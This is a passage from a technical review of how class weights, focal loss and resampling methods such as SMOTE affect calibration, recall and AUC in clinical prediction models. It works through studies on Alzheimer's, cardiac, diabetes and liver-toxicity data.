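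Class weights can also cause large calibration errors in real data. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), class-weighted models had calibration errors of 0.234 to 0.291, and refitting two of them without weights cut the error to 0.003 or less. The weighted models had calibration slopes close to 1, because with two classes a weight adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds, which doesn't change the slope. Checking only the slope would therefore have missed the problem. Isotonic recalibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from predicted risks to observed frequencies, brought every model's error to 0.005 or less without changing discrimination.

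Class weights don't always distort calibration much. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five general datasets, and class weights raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. One likely reason is that Liu let the forests grow until most leaves held a single class. A leaf that contains only positives predicts 100% whatever the weights are. Dividing such a model's outputs by the weights would add an error that the weights didn't cause, so a team should measure calibration before correcting it.

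Autor and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether weighting helps a model learn rare diseases better. They trained one set of networks with pneumonia cases, 0.3% of the training images, weighted 99 times as heavily as any other class. They trained another set without weights and applied the formula above to its outputs afterwards. Over five runs, the second set had a lower average weighted loss (0.749 against 0.805), even though only the first set had trained on that loss. With inverse-frequency weights the gap was smaller, 0.696 against 0.723.

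They argue that a heavily weighted network already gives nearly every image a high probability of pneumonia, so it gains little by learning to tell the images apart. They used the test images to pick each run's best training stage, which inflates the scores of both sets but is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in every run for pneumonia.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers developed for detecting objects in images, puts the emphasis on difficult patients instead of rare diagnoses:

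−(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

With γ = 2, focal loss is a hundredth of the usual cross-entropy loss for a patient whose correct diagnosis the model gives a probability of 90%, and about half for one at 30%. Medical teams use it against class imbalance because patients with rare diagnoses are often the difficult ones to classify.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the ideal model under focal loss still picks the most probable class but doesn't output the true probabilities. In the hypothetical clinic with a biomarker for one patient in five, the true risks of dementia are 57%, 25% and 8%. With γ = 2, the ideal outputs are 53%, 40% and 28%. All three move closer to 50% without crossing it, so every patient keeps the same label. In theory, then, focal loss alone doesn't raise recall for dementia. Any gain has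 to come from how a real network learns, or from the class weight that many versions add.

Here too, a formula can recover the true probabilities, and Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) give one in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*. They also warn that with many classes, focal loss can push very small probabilities even lower. They prove that this can't happen with two classes and conjecture that it can't with three.

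In the most recent clinical test, *On Impact of Loss Function on the Performance of Neural Networks*, May, Dondio and Caton (2026) trained three networks on 33,126 skin images with about 55 benign lesions for every melanoma. Networks trained with focal loss found 53% to 59% of the melanomas, while those trained with logit adjustment, which shifts each class's score during training according to its frequency, found 62% to 79%. May and colleagues recommend focal loss because it ranked lesions better on the two larger networks and had calibration errors of only 0.014 to 0.023. But a model that gave every lesion zero risk would have an error of about 0.018, so those errors are less impressive than they look. The study also did not include a network trained with plain cross-entropy for comparison.

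The bachelor's thesis *ECG for laboratory values* (Palanchuk, 2026) does include that comparison. The task was to sort patients by their ECGs into four ranges of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain.

| Loss | Accuracy | Average recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.4% | 41.3% | 0.714 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 47.1% | 41.3% | 0.726 |
| Weighted focal loss | 47.8% | 43.5% | 0.709 |

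Class weights alone lowered accuracy by seven points and did not improve average recall. Adding the focal term raised recall by two points, which is small enough to be chance.

Focal loss and class weights looked more useful in *Interpretable prototype learning for EGFR amplification prediction from whole-slide images in glioblastoma*, a study of a genetic change in brain tumours. On 70 outside cases, models trained with cross-entropy, focal loss and class weights each found 18 of the 20 tumours with the change. False alarms among the other 50 fell from 17 with cross-entropy to 14 with focal loss and 12 with class weights. The AUC was 0.787 for all three, so changing the threshold might have reduced false alarms just as well. The direction of the prevalence shift also helped, because two-thirds of the training tumours had the change, compared with 29% of the outside cases, and balancing the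 classes moved the model toward the new mix. If the change had been more common in the outside cases than in training, the same weights would have moved the model the wrong way.

Asymmetric loss, a related method, reduces the weight of easy negative cases more than that of positive ones. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), it had a calibration error of 0.275, against 0.055 for cross-entropy. Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the model's log-odds after training, reduced the error to 0.029.

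### Liver injury from drugs

In Lazic's main example, an ordinal regression with one score and two cut-points predicts how badly a drug harms the liver, in three ordered classes. For each of 96 compounds, the data include laboratory toxicity tests, a measure of how readily the compound dissolves in fat, and its highest concentration in patients' blood. Lazic fitted the model with and without inverse-frequency weights. Each prediction came from a model trained on the other 95 compounds.

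Overall accuracy was 0.70 for both models, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66. The classes changed much more than the averages. Lazic doesn't give recall for the middle class, but the published rates and an accuracy of 0.70 imply roughly these counts:

| Class | Compounds | Weight | Correct without weights | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 33 | 0.97 | 27 | 26 |
| Mildly toxic | 40 | 0.80 | 35 | 29 |
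| Most toxic | 23 | 1.39 | 5 | 12 |

The weighted model correctly classified seven more of the most toxic compounds and seven fewer of the rest, and six of the seven it lost were from the most common class. These changes came from a lower upper cut-point, which put more compounds of every kind in the most toxic class. The AUC for separating the most toxic compounds from the others was 0.76 without weights and 0.75 with them. The counts in the table would give balanced accuracies of 0.64 without weights and 0.68 with them, so the real gain may be larger than the published one. But the rarest class has only 23 compounds, so neither figure is precise.

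For a drug company, missing 11 of the most toxic compounds may be better than missing 18, even if 15 of the 27 compounds labelled most toxic don't belong in that class.

Lazic reports a slightly smaller calibration error without class weights (0.03) than with them (0.05), but it is unclear what these numbers measure. In the simulated example, Lazic compared the share of samples labelled positive with the true share, which tests the labels and gives little information about the probabilities. By that measure, the weighted liver model should have had the smaller error. The true number of most toxic compounds was 23, and the weighted model labelled 27 as most toxic while the unweighted model labelled only 10.

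Lazic prefers weights to a different threshold because thresholds chosen after seeing the results are often unstable. But finding the threshold that matches inverse-frequency weighting doesn't require a search. Dividing each predicted probability by the frequency of its class and choosing the class with the largest result uses the same information as the weights and keeps the original probabilities available.

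### CW-B: five heart diagnoses with gaps in the records

In *CW-B*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) assigned one of five discharge diagnoses to each of 4,354 heart patients. Of the 57 variables, 55 had missing values, and 15.5% of all values were missing. The team replaced each missing value with the median of the training patients and added an indicator for every variable to mark where values were missing. It then trained gradient-boosted trees with inverse-frequency class weights, recalculated in each of five cross-validation folds.

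The table compares CW-B with a larger boosted-tree model and with a stacking ensemble, in which a logistic regression combines the predictions of two kinds of boosted trees. The weights are relative to stable coronary disease.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Relative weight | Recall, CW-B | Recall, larger model | Recall, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable coronary disease | 1,675 | 1.0 | 86% | 87% | 70% |
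| Acute coronary syndrome | 483 | 3.5 | 46% | 45% | 61% |
| Old heart attack | 266 | 6.3 | 69% | 44% | 62% |
| Mild narrowing of the arteries | 461 | 3.6 | 68% | 62% | 77% |
| No coronary disease | 1,469 | 1.1 | 94% | 94% | 88% |

CW-B had the best accuracy (81%) and balanced accuracy (73%). Four-fifths of its gain in balanced accuracy over the larger model came from the rarest diagnosis, an old heart attack, which was not one of the team's three clinical priorities. CW-B missed more than half of the cases of acute coronary syndrome, the most urgent of those three, and labelled 46% of all acute cases, about 220 patients, as stable. The stacking ensemble detected 15 percentage points more of the acute cases, but its overall accuracy was 75%.

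The larger model differs from CW-B in size and learning rate as well as in its treatment of the classes, so a better test is CW-B with one part removed:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full CW-B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Without class weights | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Without missing indicators | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gaps left to the trees | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis. The weights and the indicators contributed about equally. Li and colleagues do not report recall by diagnosis for these reduced versions, so it is unclear whether the weights or the indicators improved recall for old heart attacks.

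The indicators may also reveal the diagnosis. The team defined the "mild narrowing" group partly by who had had an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. If any of the 57 variables come from that examination or the tests around it, the fact that a value was recorded would point to a particular diagnosis. Results would then be worse at a hospital that ordered angiograms for different patients.

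Li and colleagues do not report calibration. If the trees follow the formula, a patient with a 50% chance of stable disease and a 50% chance of an old heart attack gets an 86% probability of an old heart attack. The team could have tested this with its existing predictions.

### IMBALMED: averaging over many class mixes

Class weighting requires choosing one set of weights. *Class Balancing Diversity Multimodal Ensemble for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Early Detection* (Francesconi, di Biase and colleagues, 2024) introduces IMBALMED, which avoids this choice by training on many class mixes and averaging the results. IMBALMED uses baseline data from ADNI to predict who will have Alzheimer's disease 12, 24, 36 and 48 months later. This task excludes people who already had the disease at baseline and combines normal cognition and mild impairment into one class.

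The team divided the variables into four groups: clinical and cognitive assessments, laboratory and genetic results, brain imaging, and personal characteristics. For each group, it discarded records to create nine training sets in which the share of people with Alzheimer's ranged from 10% to 90%. It trained one model on each set, averaged the nine predicted probabilities within each group, and then averaged the four results.

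The team also deleted variables with more than 50% of values missing. Spinal-fluid tau was kept, probably because a table with one baseline row per person has far fewer missing values. The same cut-off would have removed it from Moghaddami and colleagues' visit-by-visit table.

Francesconi and colleagues measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity. They tried 25 types of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the G-mean of the classifier type that did best on separate validation data, next to that of the best of nine competing methods for imbalanced data.

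| Months ahead | Alzheimer's | No Alzheimer's | Share with Alzheimer's | IMBALMED | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 106 | 1,224 | 8% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| 24 | 196 | 963 | 17% | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| 36 | 197 | 659 | 23% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| 48 | 144 | 549 | 21% | 85.7% | 84.3% |

The methods compared with IMBALMED were designed for continuous streams of data that change over time, which makes them an odd comparison for a fixed table of about a thousand people. One scored 11.5% at 12 months, but the best came within 1.5 points of IMBALMED at every horizon and beat it at 24 months.

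The comparison with ordinary training on the unbalanced data is more relevant. IMBALMED had the higher average G-mean at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 12 months, by far the most imbalanced horizon. Francesconi and colleagues show these results only as plots, without giving numbers for the unbalanced models. The benefit changed with the horizon, but the share of people with Alzheimer's probably matters more than the number of months. A model trained on data in which 8% of people are cases rarely gives anyone a probability above 50%, which pushes recall and the G-mean toward zero. At 23%, probabilities above 50% are more common, so balancing has less room to improve the results. The team didn't test whether lowering the threshold of the unbalanced models would have closed the gap.

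The G-mean rose, fell and rose again as the horizon lengthened. Only 21% of everyone in the 48-month analysis had Alzheimer's, fewer than at 36 months. This contradicts Francesconi and colleagues' explanation that the score was high at 48 months because most people with mild impairment had developed the disease by then. The people who attended at 48 months were also a different and smaller group.

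No results by class are available for IMBALMED. A G-mean of 87% could mean that recall and specificity were both 87%, or that recall was 80% and specificity 95%, which would leave one case in five undetected. If recall and specificity were both 76.5% at 12 months, the model would correctly flag 81 people and wrongly flag 288, so about one flagged person in five would have the disease. IMBALMED also beat unbalanced training at separating normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's at baseline, but only a combined score is available for that task too.

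Another ADNI study found no benefit from weights. Akinwumi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for Alzheimer’s disease progression under extreme class imbalance*, predicted whether a participant's diagnosis would worsen within 24 months and gave those who worsened a weight of 185. Their boosted trees had an AUC of 0.901 with the weight and 0.912 without it. This is weak evidence about weights, because their labels probably miss most of the people who got worse. They counted only 13 of 2,423 participants as having worsened, whereas 196 of the 1,159 people in the IMBALMED analysis had developed Alzheimer's by 24 months. They also counted people who worsened and then improved within that time as not having worsened, which can't explain so large a difference.

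Francesconi and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and averaging over the nine mixes should distort it badly. Someone with an average risk at 12 months has an 8% chance of developing Alzheimer's. Ideal models trained on the nine mixes would give that person risks of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, which average 50%. Correcting each model's output for its training mix before averaging would bring all nine back to about 8%. The team could still lower the threshold to catch more cases, and the reported risk would be one that a patient could use.

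## Resampling in ten clinical datasets

Researchers can resample the training records instead of weighting them, usually until the two classes are the same size. *Tipping the Balance* (Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the three most common resampling methods on ten clinical datasets.

### Three ways to balance a dataset

One of the ten datasets comes from an American health survey, and the task is to find people with undiagnosed type 2 diabetes. About 1,800 of the 45,431 participants (4.0%) had it.

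Random undersampling keeps the 1,800 cases and 1,800 randomly chosen non-cases, which discards 92% of the data. Random oversampling keeps everyone and copies cases until there are 43,600, so each case appears 24 times on average. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) also increases the cases to 43,600, but it adds invented patients instead of copies. It takes a real case, finds the most similar real cases (usually five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between the original and one of them. For example, a 50-year-old with a body mass index of 30 and a 60-year-old with an index of 36 might produce a 55-year-old with an index of 33.

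SMOTE's interpolation between patients works poorly for yes/no variables, because a point between a smoker and a non-smoker gets a meaningless fractional value for smoking. Indicators for missing values have the same problem. Koch Andersen's team also warns that SMOTE can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have.

Most resampling methods can't handle missing values. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026), a study of 17,018 Brazilian hospital patients with COVID-19, used boosted trees that accept missing values but still had to impute them for most of its resampling experiments.

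### What balancing does to a 4% risk

Balancing by resampling should distort the risks in the same way as inverse-frequency class weights, by multiplying every patient's odds of having the disease by the same factor:

reported odds = true odds × (number without the disease ÷ number with it)

When 4% of patients have the disease, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds by 96/4 = 24. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The balanced model predicts odds of 24 to 9, a risk of 73%.

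| True risk | Reported after 1:1 balancing | Reported after 1:4 balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 6% |
| 4% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 40% |
| 20% | 86% | 60% |

Koch Andersen's team tested only 1:1 balancing and suggested that a milder ratio such as 1:4 might distort the predicted risks less. A milder ratio would distort them less, but they would still be far too high.

The calibration intercept measures this error. It is the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its predicted risks right on average, so a negative value means that the risks are too high. Multiplying the odds by 24 adds 3.18 to the log-odds, so the intercept should be about −3.2. On the diabetes data, the team's boosted trees had an intercept of −3.27 after oversampling and −3.42 after undersampling, compared with −0.20 on the original data. In a dataset where 11.1% of patients had blocked coronary arteries, the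 expected intercept was −2.08, and the logistic regressions had intercepts of −2.08 after oversampling, −2.12 after undersampling and −2.05 after SMOTE.

### Fifteen models with and without resampling

The ten datasets cover 605,842 patients, three-quarters of them in two datasets. The smallest has 205 people with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose sensors. The team invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix in the training data, and kept the test data unchanged. Five datasets had two models each and the other five had one, for a total of 15. The table shows one model per dataset and lists the values after resampling in the order oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE.

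| Outcome | Frequency | Model | AUC, original | AUC, resampled | Brier, original | Brier, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.027 | 0.162 / 0.184 / 0.043 |
| Low glucose next week, type 1 diabetes | 9.6% | Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.170 / 0.170 / 0.164 |
| Raised ketones, type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.144 | 0.209 / 0.216 / 0.209 |
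| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | Boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.156 | 0.164 / 0.174 / 0.170 |
| Death in hospital with sepsis | 7.4% | Boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.225 / 0.226 / 0.225 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | Neural network | 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.098 | 0.173 / 0.183 / 0.160 |
| Cardiovascular death in prediabetes | about 3% | Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.201 | 0.197 / 0.281 / 0.176 |
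| Blocked coronary arteries | 11.1% | Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.201 / 0.212 / 0.198 |
| Low glucose in intensive care | 1.85% | Random forest | 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.016 | 0.017 / 0.118 / 0.020 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.034 | 0.037 / 0.155 / 0.35 |

(The last value is probably a misprint for 0.035.)

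The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The change for undersampling could easily be chance. The typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The score got worse for all 15 models with undersampling and for 14 with each of the other two methods.

Some of the resampled models had worse Brier scores than a model that gives everyone the average risk. In the diabetes survey, giving everyone a risk of 4% would score about 0.04, while the trees scored 0.162 after oversampling and 0.184 after undersampling. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, where the disease frequency was 11.4%, SMOTE raised the Brier score of the logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130, while giving everyone the average risk would score 0.10.

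Koch Andersen's team reports that oversampling and undersampling each typically lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure closely related to average precision) by 0.10. This is probably a misprint for 0.01, because no model in the team's results lost more than 0.07 with either method, and most lost about 0.01.

### The datasets that departed from the pattern

Undersampling raised the AUC of the random forest that predicted low glucose in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91 and its calibration slope from 0.11 to 0.56. However, its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. A slope of 0.11 means that the forest's predicted risks were far too extreme, and 0.56 is still poor. Koch Andersen's team suggests that, with 3.7 million measurements, undersampling may have changed the tree splits in a way that improved the ranking. Another possibility is that the original forest gave many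 patients a risk of exactly zero and so couldn't rank them against each other.

Oversampling and SMOTE slightly improved the Brier score of the model for cardiovascular death, but the original model was already badly calibrated, with an intercept of −3.30. Balancing an outcome with a frequency of about 3% should give an intercept of about −3.5, so the original regression may already have used class weights. If so, this dataset has no model fitted without balancing to compare with. Undersampling and SMOTE cut the model's AUC from 0.73 to 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

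The results for low glucose in type 1 diabetes don't fit the stated frequency of 9.6%. A model that predicted a 9.6% risk for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.087, but the boosted trees scored 0.138 despite nearly perfect calibration. Balancing also shifted their intercept by only 0.9, which fits a frequency of about 29%. The modelling may have used a different selection of weeks from the one described.

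Oversampling did little harm to some flexible models. For death within 48 hours, it raised the Brier score only from 0.034 to 0.037, while undersampling raised it to 0.155. This is probably because boosted trees can put the copies of one patient in a small leaf and leave the predictions for everyone else almost unchanged. However, the model's calibration slope still fell from 0.87 to 0.66, so its predicted risks became too extreme.

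### What earlier simulations found

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues had found the same pattern for logistic regression. In their ovarian cancer data, the intercept was 0.06 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. They also simulated 24 scenarios. In those where 1% of patients had the disease, the typical intercept after resampling was −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 that the formula predicts. Resampling did not typically raise the AUC in any scenario.

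Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended this to six algorithms. They simulated 18 scenarios by varying the frequency of the outcome (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the sample size, and generated 2,000 datasets for each. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have undersampling built in. Models trained without correction were always, on average, at least as well calibrated as models trained with it.

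The table covers the other four algorithms in a scenario with 8 predictors and an outcome frequency of 2%. The four values are for no resampling, undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE.

| Algorithm | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.54 / 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 / 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 1.41 / 0.96 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
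| Random forest | 0.78 / 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 1.18 / 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.52 / 0.25 / 0.22 |

Resampling clearly improved the AUC of the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and it helped the random forest a little. But their best AUC was 0.84, which plain logistic regression reached without resampling. The simulated data suited logistic regression well, so the other algorithms might compare better with it on real data.

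Carriero's team then used real records from 34,098 intensive-care patients to predict death within 90 days. Every corrected model overestimated the risk, including the random forest with oversampling, which had usually been well calibrated in the simulations.

### Can recalibration repair the risks?

The simplest recalibration adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. When Van den Goorbergh's team did this after resampling, the typical intercept returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left about 25 patients with the disease and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors.

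Carriero's team used the same method, but it often wasn't enough because adding a constant doesn't change the slope. After SMOTE, the boosted trees in the table had a slope of 0.22 both before and after recalibration. With that slope, if the model puts one patient's odds at 20 times another's, the real odds are only about twice as high. A method that also refits the slope, such as Platt scaling, should correct more of the miscalibration, but the team didn't test one.

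A team that knows the original class frequencies can also correct the predictions with a formula, as Saerens and colleagues did for prevalence shift. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) propose such a correction in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In their simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, correcting the balanced models generally improved their calibration and left their AUC unchanged.

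Like the correction for class weights, this one fails when the model's predictions don't reflect the full change in the class mix. For death within 48 hours, dividing the odds by 21 would roughly correct the undersampled trees' predictions but make the oversampled trees' predictions much worse.

Even successful recalibration may only bring a model back to the performance it would have had without resampling. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients who reach hospital late, a logistic regression trained with SMOTE had a Brier score of 0.180 at a second hospital. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.123 but required outcomes from that hospital's patients. The same regression trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 with no recalibration.

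In that study, the SMOTE model's predicted risks were too low instead of too high. This would make sense if most of the patients arrived late, because balancing lowers the predicted risk of the more common class. The sepsis model had the same reversal because it predicted survival, and balancing made survival seem too unlikely.

### Why moving the threshold gives the same recall

Resampled models often find many more of the patients with a rare disease because resampling raises the predicted risks, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. When 4% of patients have the disease, a model trained on balanced classes gives a patient with a true risk of 4% a predicted risk of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, it therefore picks the same patients as an unbalanced model with a threshold of 4%.

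Real models follow this only approximately, though the ovarian cancer models came close. The COVID-19 study shows the effects of lowering the threshold in more detail. Its model predicted which patients would need dialysis, and 9.5% of all patients did. The table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 patients, 95 of whom need dialysis.

| Threshold | Recall | Patients found | False alarms | Precision |
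|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 35 | 31 | 54% |
| 20% | 70% | 67 | 81 | 45% |
| 10% | 84% | 80 | 119 | 40% |

The researchers got these results without changing the training data.

A threshold also reflects how many false alarms a doctor will accept. As van den Goorbergh's team explains, treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A threshold of 4% means accepting up to 24. Balancing the classes automatically sets that limit based on how rare the disease is instead of how harmful each kind of error would be.

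Resampling is also hard to correct for if nobody knows it was done. Suppose a clinic tests everyone with a reported risk above 10%, using a model trained on balanced data, and 4% of its patients have the disease. A reported risk of 10% then corresponds to a true risk of 0.46%, so the clinic would accept up to 216 unnecessary tests for each case instead of nine.

Van den Goorbergh's team measured this cost with net benefit, which adds up the patients correctly treated and subtracts the unnecessary treatments:

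net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (t ÷ (1 − t)) × (false positives ÷ N)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. The resampled ovarian cancer models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so at those thresholds doctors would have done better to refer nobody than to follow the models.

### The case for resampling

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients at an Amsterdam hospital would have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. About 10% did. The table gives results for four of their six algorithms with no resampling, with undersampling to a 1:1 ratio, and with SMOTE to the same ratio.

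| Algorithm | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9% / 66% / 72% | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | 17% / 73% / 88% | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.91 |
| Random forest | 8% / 73% / 88% | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.93 |
| Neural network | 22% / 68% / 91% | 0.74 / 0.78 / 0.93 |

A lower threshold would give the same increase in recall. The increase in AUC, which would be a real advantage, is probably an artefact. Welvaars's team resampled only the training data, but seems to have calculated the scores by cross-validation within each resampled dataset. If so, the test folds included synthetic patients, who could lie between two real patients in the training folds. A flexible model would classify them easily. This would explain why AUC rose sharply with SMOTE but hardly changed with undersampling, which creates no synthetic patients, and why logistic regression gained nothing.

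The precision figures also make more sense if half of the test patients were readmissions. After undersampling, the logistic regression had a recall of 66% and a precision of 70%. Among 1,000 patients with 100 readmissions, that would mean finding 66 of them with only 28 false alarms. Before undersampling, the model would have found 9, with 8 false alarms. Such an improvement is hard to reconcile with an AUC that stayed at 0.77.

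Welvaars's team acknowledges that resampling made the models overestimate risk, but argues that they could still be useful when doctors only need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients. This is true if, say, a ward has time to phone only the 50 patients most likely to come back, because then only the ranking matters. Recall at a 50% threshold doesn't matter in that case either, so resampling would have to improve the ranking to be worth doing. The neural network and the support vector machine did gain a little from undersampling, which agrees with Carriero's result for support vector machines.

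Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, ran a fairer test, because they chose the best threshold for every model, resampled or not, and compared the models by F1 score. In predicting deaths in intensive care, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.677 on the original data, 0.617 after oversampling and 0.500 after undersampling. Oversampling raised the random forest's F1 from 0.755 to 0.764, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs.

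The strongest evidence for oversampling came from BERT, a language model the team trained to find sentences describing drug side effects. Its F1 rose from 0.743 to 0.780, which may be a real gain, though its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.953. The team recommends oversampling or class weights for complex models and advises against undersampling and SMOTE. It doesn't report calibration, so the study doesn't show whether the higher F1 scores came with less accurate risk estimates.

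Another argument is that AUC is the wrong measure. The COVID-19 study's model had an AUC of 0.928 for dialysis, but at the 50% threshold it missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. In the same study, resampling could change recall and precision a lot while barely changing the AUC. For deaths, one form of undersampling reduced the gap between recall for patients who died and recall for survivors from 0.230 to 0.043, while the AUC went from 0.945 to 0.941.

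AUC alone can hide a model that misses most of the patients with a rare outcome. But with a threshold of 20%, the unresampled model does at least as well as the resampled one on the measure used to compare them, with a recall of 88% for deaths and 90% for survivors. Reporting calibration, along with recall and precision at the threshold doctors will use, would reveal the problem without resampling.

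### More than two diagnoses

The models in these studies all predict a yes/no outcome, and none predicts several ordered diagnoses over a series of visits. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, the protocol for a review of studies published from 2009 to 2024, is also limited to yes/no outcomes. The review is meant to assess whether the effect of resampling depends on sample size, model type or how rare the outcome is.

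The arithmetic should also apply to three diagnoses, with a separate factor for each pair. But in a follow-up study the factors change between visits. In Hong and colleagues' counts from ADNI, balancing the classes would multiply the odds of dementia versus mild impairment by 3.1 at baseline and by 1.5 at month 24. Resampling every visit to the same class ratio would therefore distort the risks by different amounts at different visits.

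Researchers also can't freely discard or copy single visits when a model needs each person's whole history. Moghaddami's team instead discarded entire sequences from stable patients, which balanced converters against stable patients but not the three diagnoses. SMOTE would be harder to apply because two people's histories can differ in length and timing, and a history interpolated between them may not describe a possible course of the disease.
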